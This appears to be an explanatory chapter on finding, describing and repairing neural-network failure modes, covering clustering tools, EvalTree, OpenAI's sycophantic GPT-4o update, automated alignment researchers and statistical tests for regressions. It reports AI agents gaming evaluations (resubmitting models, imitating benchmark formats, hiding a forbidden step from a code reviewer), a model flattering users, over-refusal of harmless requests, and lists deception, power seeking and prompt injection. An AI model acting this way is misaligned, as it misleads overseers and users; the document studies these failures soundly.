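In one example, a network that checks whether car seats are occupied fails on child seats with a bag in them. If a pool of 10,000 new images contains 200 of such seats, labelling 300 images at random would find about 6 of them. If HUDD selects the 300 images instead, and half of them show such seats, the same amount of labelling would find 150.

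The researchers call the groups "root-cause clusters", but the root cause here is a property that the images share, such as the bag. This describes the failure mode more than it explains it, since it leaves open why the network misreads the bag. The description is still enough for some decisions, such as which failures to fix first. Bags in child seats may be common, but they lead only to false alarms, while a misread gaze could keep the car from detecting that the driver is not watching the road. If retraining on more images of child seats with objects in them does not work, the manufacturer can add a radar sensor.

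HUDD selects images by their distance from a cluster, so it would pick the same images from a pool whatever description the engineer wrote in step 3. SEDE, a later tool presented in Fahmy's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair*, relies on the description itself. It works with the simulator that produced the network's training images and expresses each failure mode as a logical condition on the simulator's settings. A condition might be "head turned more than 40 degrees and light from the left". The simulator can then generate as many new training images that meet the condition as the engineer wants. A third tool, SAFE, clusters images by the features that a general-purpose network computes from them, so it doesn't need access to the internals of the failing network.

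Attaoui and colleagues compared 99 variants of the clustering step on six networks. They created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting or a badly configured camera, and checked whether the clustering recovered those causes. With the best variants, on average 94.3% of the images in a cluster shared one cause, and the clusters covered 96.7% of the causes. The results held for causes responsible for fewer than 10% of the failures. Planted causes probably leave more obvious traces than many natural ones. In an earlier user study by the same group, five random images per cluster were enough for people to identify the cause. Johnson and colleagues, however, found that people described failures in everyday photographs correctly only about half the time.

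A well-formed cluster doesn't guarantee that retraining on similar images will help. Any extra images may improve a network, so the natural control is to retrain on the same number of randomly chosen images. Fahmy compares SEDE with HUDD and a random baseline, and describes the tools as successful on seven networks from the car industry.

### Writing training questions for a model's weaknesses

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, tested the idea on language models with several controls. Their method uses a model's benchmark results to produce a weakness profile, a list of short descriptions of skills at which the model does badly. A language model first describes the skill that each question requires. The program then clusters these descriptions and keeps splitting the clusters until it reaches single questions. This gives a tree running from broad skills to narrow ones, and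 a language model names each branch by summarising the branches below it.

To find weaknesses, the program tests whether the model's accuracy on a branch is significantly below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40% and a branch has 40 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 40% would get 10 or fewer right about 3.5% of the time, and 11 or fewer about 7% of the time. So at the 5% level, the branch counts as a weakness only if the model gets 10 or fewer right. The program also requires every sizeable sub-branch to be weak. If a model does badly in algebra only because it fails at abstract algebra, the profile should list abstract algebra rather than algebra as a whole.

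Zeng and colleagues used weakness profiles to generate training data for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, and for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming problems. They built the profiles from one part of each benchmark and tested the trained models on the rest. EvalTree found nine weaknesses in mathematics and five in programming. For each training example, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question aimed at one of these weaknesses, chosen at random, and answered it.

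They compared this with four other ways of obtaining questions:

- generating them from a general description of the whole benchmark
- using weaknesses from TextDiff, in which a language model compares 50 failed questions with 50 solved ones
- using weaknesses from QualEval, which sorts questions into a flat list of 20 skills
- taking questions directly from the part of the benchmark used for profiling

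Every strategy supplied only 128 examples, and the researchers repeated each training run with five random seeds. EvalTree's questions gave the highest accuracy on both benchmarks, slightly ahead of questions taken from the benchmark itself.

| | MATH | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| After training, EvalTree | 52.4% | 36.9% |
| After training, EvalTree with a different tree | 52.9% | 33.4% |

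The gain on MATH was 2.5 times the gain from the general description, so the general description must have added about 1.5 points. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers in every case, so learning from them cannot explain the difference. The choice of questions must matter, which is fairly direct evidence that knowing where a model fails helps to improve it.

It is less clear how much the written descriptions contributed. GPT-4o mini also received five example questions with each request, and for the weakness-guided strategies these came from the weak area. A control with the same examples and no description would separate the two effects. The researchers measured accuracy on the whole test set, so their results do not show whether accuracy rose in the nine weak areas or elsewhere. On DS-1000, changing the clustering algorithm reduced the gain by 3.5 points, or almost half, so the benefit can depend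 heavily on how the program groups the questions.

A profile can also be misleading. When Zeng and colleagues applied EvalTree to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, GPT-4 appeared weak at "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication" on sensitive topics. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and GPT-4 tended to refuse them. When only one of the two answers was toxic, voters preferred it 87% of the time in this branch, compared with 51% across the benchmark. A developer who collected data to fix this apparent weakness would have trained the model to comply with toxic requests.

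### A reward signal that encouraged flattery

Training on users' preferences caused a more public failure at OpenAI. On 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

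Offline evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead with the update. The testers had noticed a real problem, but nobody had described it precisely enough to measure.

OpenAI first edited the model's system prompt, then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would adjust its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy and test for it before release. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when scores are good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try certain updates early. OpenAI's diagnosis is plausible, but neither post reports an experiment that removes only the new reward signal.

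### Automated researchers working from descriptions

When a failure is clearly described and can be measured, as sycophancy now can with several public benchmarks, AI agents can search for changes to training that reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this for ten failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where some of the research took place.

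| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
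| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Their briefing defined the failure and named three to five benchmarks, with the model's current score on each and a one-line hint about what would improve it. The agents never received the benchmarks' test questions, so they worked from descriptions of the failures and any examples they could produce themselves. They could also read a survey of earlier research and one another's results. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on a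 single GPU and could not use answers written by a stronger model.

For each benchmark, the researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a method raises a benchmark score from 0.60 to 0.70, it has achieved a quarter of the possible 0.40 improvement. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which favors methods that improve all of them. Shares of 40%, 40% and 10% give about 25%, and the result is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

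On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the briefing had not mentioned. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also ran audits with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents scenarios to provoke the failure and rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. The new methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of these audits, but a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better audit result. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, the winning method 5.7, and a method from the middle of the leaderboard 5.4.

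### The methods they found

The agents' best method against deception turned a description of the failure into training data. The target model could correctly name Canberra as the capital of Australia, for instance, but it repeated a false claim when a user put one in a text for it to continue. Training the model to contradict such texts could teach it to contradict everything, so the agent built pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. It trained the model to continue from the true statement and correct the false one, using the model's own answers as targets. Additional examples taught the model to keep following harmless formatting instructions. The method achieved 82% of the possible improvement.

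Just over half of the 1,601 methods used matched pairs of this kind. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains on a good and a bad answer to the same prompt. The usual version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

−log σ(β log[π(good)/π₀(good)] − β log[π(bad)/π₀(bad)])

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, σ is the same function as in the attention gates, and β controls the strength of the effect. At the start the two ratios are both 1 and the loss is 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, a β of 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.63. Ordinary fine-tuning only increases the probability of the good answer, whereas DPO also discourages the bad one.

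The researchers tested whether data or the objective mattered more by repeating the search for sycophancy with restrictions:

| What the agents could change | Best result |
|---|---|
| Choice of public data, with ordinary fine-tuning | 6.0% |
| Any data they could construct, with ordinary fine-tuning | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus a term that keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

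For example, the frozen copy can answer a question without the user's pressure, which provides the trained model with the answer it would otherwise have given. Better data alone achieved little here, while EvalTree improved its models with ordinary fine-tuning on 128 examples. One likely reason is that EvalTree's answers came from a more capable model. Sycophancy is also a different kind of failure from not knowing how to solve an equation. But each row in the table is a single run on one failure, so the small difference between the first two rows could easily be chance.

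Changing only the data also achieved more in an early test on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 could create training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 but could not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of roughly 2,400 examples brought the model to 65% on a Petri audit of the ten failures, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. This does not mean that 2,400 examples can replace Anthropic's usual training, because the unfinished model had already had some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced the score.

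An agent that works towards one narrow measure can find a fix that doesn't work on related benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method achieved 71% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two related ones.

### Side effects and cheating

All ten reported methods made the models worse at following instructions. For the methods targeting prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy and hallucination, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The method for reward hacking also lowered scores on school mathematics by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their test sets were so small that the check could only detect drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 points. They acknowledge that it can only rule out a collapse. Their summary that the methods "largely"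 preserve general capability seems generous for the worst cases.

Refusing harmless requests was another problem. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. The highest-scoring submission reached 48 on the combined safety measure, compared with 22 for the best one that passed every check, but it refused more harmless requests than the original model. Without a check for such refusals, the search would have selected a safer-looking but less useful model. Of the 73 submissions that failed a check, 69 failed that one.

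The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. None of these attempts became a reported method.

### The comparison with human researchers

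Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to reach that point.

The design of the comparison strongly favours the agents. The human researchers submitted a written plan and never saw a score, while the agents could test and revise their methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, which a few rounds of testing might well have changed. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods each had a measurement error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would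 be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

In a fairer test, the agents started from a human idea in 30 runs and chose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent's idea were already much alike, since both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

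The agents also depended on people, who had already described the ten failures and built tests for them. An agent that optimised OpenAI's offline scores in April 2025 would have had no reason to avoid sycophancy. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) raises the related concern that automated research with hard-to-check results could look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

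### Written reflection compared with a numerical reward

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a written account of failures can be more useful than a score. GEPA improves the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives with each task. It runs the model on a few examples and gives a second language model a record of each run, along with written feedback such as an error message. The second model identifies what went wrong and rewrites the prompt. GEPA keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, so it can keep a prompt that solves an unusual case even if that prompt's average score is low.

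The researchers compared GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the network itself. GRPO samples several answers to the same question, gives each a numerical reward, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. GEPA achieved better results on average with up to 35 times fewer runs of the model.

This suggests that a description of a failure contains useful information that a single number leaves out. But GEPA changes only the prompt, so it does not redesign the network. The two methods also differ in what they change, not just in the feedback they use, and rewriting instructions may need fewer attempts than adjusting a network's weights. To isolate the value of written feedback, researchers would have to give the same prompt-writing model only the scores and measure how much worse it does.

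## Checking whether the redesign worked

If the retrained network is tested on the failure cases that led to the redesign, the number it gets right will usually look good even if the redesign did nothing. The engineer chose those cases because the old network got them wrong, so the old network's score on them is zero and the new network can only match or beat it.

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) shows how large this effect can be. It reports results for two networks of the same design, trained separately on ImageNet, with almost the same error rate (30.24% and 30.29%). On 6.44% of all images, the second network was wrong where the first had been right, so it must have corrected the first network's errors on about 6.39% of images, or about 21% of those errors. An engineer who inspected 100 of the first network's errors and retrained the same design would find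 about 21 of them "fixed".

Testing the new network on the inspected cases has other problems. The engineer designed the changes to fix those cases and may have added some to the training data, so the network could have memorised them. The old network also got all of them wrong, so they cannot show whether the new one fails on cases the old one got right.

Tests based on known failures are useful for catching old faults that return. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of tests that includes previously observed failures, and running it whenever the model or its prompts change. Failing one of these tests is a clear warning, though a pass is weak evidence that the failure mode has gone.

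### New cases of the same mode

A fair test needs inputs that played no part in the redesign. It can work like this:

1. Write down a description of the failure mode and leave it unchanged from then on. It should describe the inputs ("a bicycle at night") and not the mistake ("a bicycle labelled as a motorbike"), so that it also covers cases the old network gets right.
2. Collect new inputs that nobody used to find the mode or train either network.
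3. Ask someone who has not seen either network's answers to decide which inputs match the description.
4. Run both networks on every input that matches.

Step 3 matters because some inputs will be borderline. Suppose 120 photographs match and the new network gets 42 of them wrong, an error rate of 35%. If the person sorting them knows the network's answers, they might decide that 10 of the 42 are too blurred to count as bicycles. The error rate then falls to 29%, although the network is the same. Two people can also sort the photographs separately, and frequent disagreement would suggest that the description is too vague.

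Altered copies of old inputs, such as the digit images that the correction study reused with fresh noise, are only partly new. But finding entirely new cases of a rare failure mode takes a lot of work. If 1.2% of photographs show a bicycle at night, someone has to look through about 10,000 to find 120.

### Observed and unobserved failures

Tanno, Pradier and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in defining a repair in *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind*. They divide failures into types and, within each type, separate the failures users have observed from those nobody has observed yet. A repair generalises well if it uses the observed failures to correct unobserved ones of the same type. It should also preserve the model's accuracy on everything else.

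Their method assumes that harmful training examples, such as wrongly labelled ones, caused the failures. It first trains the model a little further on the observed failures with their correct answers. A penalty keeps the connection strengths close to their old values. Each training example z then gets the score

log p(z | old model) − log p(z | updated model)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. Suppose the training data contains a seven that somebody labelled as a one. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.6 before the update and 0.2 after it, the score is log 3, or about 1.1. A positive score means that the example conflicts with the correct answers to the failures. A correctly labelled example whose probability rises from 0.8 to 0.9 scores about −0.12. Finally, the method reduces the influence of the highest-scoring examples by training the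 model to find their labels less likely, again with a penalty on large changes.

Tanno and colleagues tried this on small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In one experiment, they swapped some training labels between similar classes, such as ones and sevens or cats and dogs. They gave the method half of the network's test errors and held back the other half to represent unobserved failures. They then removed the highest-scoring training examples and trained the network further. This raised accuracy on the failures more than the older methods did, without hurting accuracy on the other test cases. All the methods did better than removing training examples at random.

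In another experiment, the researchers added random noise to 30% of the training images in four classes. The method selected mostly ambiguous images from other classes and few of the noisy ones. Removing the selected images corrected more of the failures than removing all the noisy images, which corrected few. This is a good reason to test a suspected cause even when it seems as obvious as the noise did here.

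Holding back half the failures is much better than testing on the inspected ones, but chance can still affect the result. The old network got every held-back case wrong, so any further training would probably correct some of them. The comparison with random removal helps to account for this. In the experiment with swapped labels, the researchers also treated all the test errors as one group, so the result does not show that the method can repair one described failure mode at a time.

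### A worked comparison

Suppose a network labels street photographs and often fails on bicycles at night. An engineer adds night photographs of bicycles to the training data and retrains it. A new test set of 10,000 photographs contains 120 that match the description. The results are:

| | Cases | Errors before | Fixed | Newly broken | Errors after | McNemar statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
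| Bicycles at night | 120 | 72 | 38 | 8 | 42 | 19.6 |
| Everything else | 9,880 | 494 | 40 | 65 | 519 | 6.0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 566 | 78 | 73 | 561 | 0.2 |

McNemar's test compares two networks on the same inputs. It ignores cases that both get right or both get wrong, since those do not help to tell the networks apart. If neither network were better, a case on which they differ would be equally likely to be fixed or newly broken. With b fixed and c newly broken, the statistic is

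(b − c)² / (b + c)

For bicycles at night, the statistic is 30²/46, or about 19.6. If the networks were equally good, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time and reach 19.6 about once in 100,000 times.

The new network handles bicycles at night better. The error rate there fell from 60% to 35%, although the network still makes more than half as many errors as before. It does slightly worse on everything else. The 25 additional errors are a small share of 9,880 cases, but a statistic as large as 6.0 would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Overall accuracy has hardly changed, and the total hides both effects because the 25 additional errors nearly cancel out the 30 fewer on bicycles at night.

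The change in total errors also depends on how common the failure mode is. The error rate fell by 25 percentage points on bicycles at night and rose by about 0.25 points on everything else, so the redesign reduces total errors only if bicycles at night make up more than about 1% of inputs. Per 10,000 photographs, the new network would make about 101 fewer errors if they made up 5% of inputs, and about 13 more if they made up 0.5%. An engineer who collects extra cases of a rare mode should therefore not just add them to the test set and report the total.

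A small test could easily miss the improvement. With 12 bicycles instead of 120, the same proportions would give about 4 fixed and 1 newly broken, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in 37.5% of such tests.

### Ruling out other explanations

McNemar's test shows that these two trained networks differ, but not that the redesign caused the difference. Three controls help rule out other explanations.

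To test whether the original network was an unlucky run, the engineer can retrain the old design with new random seeds, which set the network's starting values and other random choices in training. Yan and colleagues compared two large networks that differed only in their starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they gave different predictions for 10.4% of the images. For language tasks, *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found that changing only the seed could turn up to 3.56% of cases from right to wrong.

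If the old design is trained five more times and makes between 68 and 75 errors on the 120 bicycles each time, an unlucky run is unlikely to explain the drop from 72 to 42. If one of those runs makes only 45 errors, the original failure may have been partly due to chance in training. The new design also needs several runs, since its 42 errors could be a lucky result.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) describes it as safe to vary the seed to measure how sensitive training is to it, but risky to compare models by varying only the seed. One reason for caution is that other settings also affect the results. If the engineer tuned the learning rate only for the new design, running more seeds would not make the comparison fair.

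Another control is to retrain the old design with the same number of extra photographs, chosen at random. If errors on bicycles at night fall as much, the network only needed more data and the description of the failure mode added nothing. Both runs should also use the same number of training steps. For a change to the architecture, the equivalent control is to add the same number of parameters elsewhere, as Qiu and colleagues did when they compared attention gates with extra attention heads.

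*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result, although it tested repairs to individual answers, not a redesign of the model. When a language model retried 1,068 questions it had got wrong, it solved 18.5% with a diagnosis of its mistake and 15.1% without one, so the diagnosis added only 3.4 percentage points.

The last control is to remove the change from the new version and leave everything else in place. The team may also have corrected labels, updated software or trained for longer between the two versions. If the errors return when they remove only the night photographs of bicycles and retrain, the photographs probably made the difference. If the errors stay low, one of the other changes must have helped.

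When a provider hosts the model, customers may not be able to keep the old version unchanged. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a small manual study, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day but failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the service, though random variation in the model's output might also explain it. Running the old and new versions at the same time is safer than relying on saved scores for the old one.

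These controls can show that a change worked without confirming why. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports separately whether a repair worked and whether tests supported the explanation for it. Its system uses AI agents to find failures, propose explanations and try repairs. The repairs it describes in detail are new prompts or extra processing steps around an unchanged model. The system specifies what each explanation predicts before testing it, then compares the repaired version with the original on held-out cases. One repair for reading charts fixed 45 cases and broke 6, and the tests supported its explanation. A repair for questions about audio fixed 30 cases and broke 8, but none of the proposed explanations passed its test.

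The evidence for the explanations is weaker than the evidence for the repairs. Liu and colleagues tested the explanations on the same data they had used to find the failures, because the held-out sets contained too few cases of each mode. They also did not compare their system with agents that have the same computing budget but look for repairs without a diagnosis, and they leave that comparison to future work. The benefit of diagnosis in their system is therefore still uncertain.

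### Newly broken cases

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Yan and colleagues define the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test cases. In the worked example, it is 73 out of 10,000, or 0.73%. Some later studies divide by only the cases that the old model got right, which can give a much higher rate. For bicycles at night, the 8 negative flips are 6.7% of all 120 cases but 16.7% of the 48 that the old model got right.

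A more accurate network can still get inputs wrong that the old one got right. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet with a much more accurate network, about 3% of the images flipped from right to wrong. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that up to three in ten of an updated language system's errors were new, and that the negative flip rate could exceed the gain in accuracy. *ELODI* (2022) reports that the new model makes some of these mistakes with high confidence.

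Engineers can discourage negative flips during training. Yan and colleagues add a penalty when the new network's outputs differ from the old network's, with extra weight on training examples that the old network got right. In the experiment with two runs of the same design, this reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%. *MUSCLE* (2024) trains a small add-on for an updated language model with a similar aim. For a redesign, the penalty should be weak on examples of the failure mode, where the new network's outputs have to differ from the old one's.

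Recent studies have found many negative flips between versions of language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, released between late 2023 and spring 2025. It tested them on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The "newly wrong" columns count only questions that the older model answered correctly.

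| Update | MMLU-Pro, change in accuracy (points) | MMLU-Pro, newly wrong | GSM8K, change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K, newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29.1%) | +4.8 | 85 of 1,047 (8.1%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | +1.8 | 234 of 826 (28.3%) | +12.7 | 132 of 559 (23.6%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | +8.2 | 274 of 999 (27.4%) | +9.2 | 45 of 1,075 (4.2%) |
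| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) | +35.6 | 32 of 657 (4.9%) |

On MMLU-Pro, after every update, the model missed about a quarter or more of the questions it had previously answered correctly, even when overall accuracy rose by 14 points. Some of those earlier correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the losses were more common where the old model had been unsure. The loss rates on GSM8K were mostly much lower.

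Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10% of questions with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. Only one of the three updates they tested this way showed a clear net gain, of three more correct solutions on 164 programming problems (1.8 percentage points). This approach fixes some negative flips but also loses some of the new model's improvements.

A single answer can be misleading when a model's answers vary from run to run. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, but while Qwen3 was reliably better on 306 questions, it was reliably worse on 254, and it did worse overall on the law questions. For the update from Llama 3 to 3.1, scoring one answer per question missed 42% of the reliable changes, and 25% of the changes it found were not reliable. Cacioli estimates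 that three answers per question are enough for a fairly reliable comparison.

The loss on law questions would be hard to see in either a list of individual answers or an overall score. *CASPER* (2026) supports testing updates by slice for this reason. *Alteron* (2026) takes a related approach with text classifiers, altering inputs in ways that should not change the answer. Across three updates, it flagged 16 cases of worse behaviour, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Some new versions did worse on these tests despite being better overall.

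### Several rounds of redesign

Teams rarely stop after one redesign, and a test becomes less reliable each time they use it to choose what to do next. If a team tries ten redesigns on the same 120 bicycles and keeps the best, it will probably overestimate the improvement, just as the best of the automated researchers' 150 or so methods probably scored too high. The team needs new cases to measure the chosen design, and more new cases for the next round if those results influence what it tries next.

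One failure mode can also replace another. If the training data now contains many more bicycles at night, the network may start to label motorbikes at night as bicycles. The 120 test cases cannot reveal this error because they all contain bicycles, but some of the 65 newly broken cases might. The engineer should group the new network's errors from scratch instead of only checking the modes from the last round. A network can do well on existing tests and still have a failure that none of them measures, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update.

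Testing many modes produces chance findings, just as testing many features does. With 20 modes that the redesign does not affect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is about 64% (assuming the tests are independent). EvalRx can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit such findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most

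0.05 × k / m

The engineer then accepts the first k results, and on average no more than about 5% of accepted results should be false. Suppose the three smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first three are 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.0075, so only the first two results pass. The chart-reading study by Liu and colleagues applied this procedure to nine possible signs of the failure, and one passed.

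The same correction makes real damage harder to detect. If the 25 additional errors in the worked example are spread across 20 slices, probably no slice will show a significant increase. It is better to decide in advance how much damage is acceptable and check whether the test is large enough to detect that amount.

Small losses can also add up over several redesigns. If a team accepts any redesign that raises the error rate on other cases by less than 0.3 percentage points, five rounds that each add 25 errors would all pass, but together they would raise errors on the 9,880 other cases from 494 to 619. Liu and colleagues therefore propose comparing each new version with both the original and the previous one, and using new cases in every round. They have not yet tested this over several rounds, so it is unclear whether the benefits of successive repairs accumulate or later repairs start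 to undo earlier ones.
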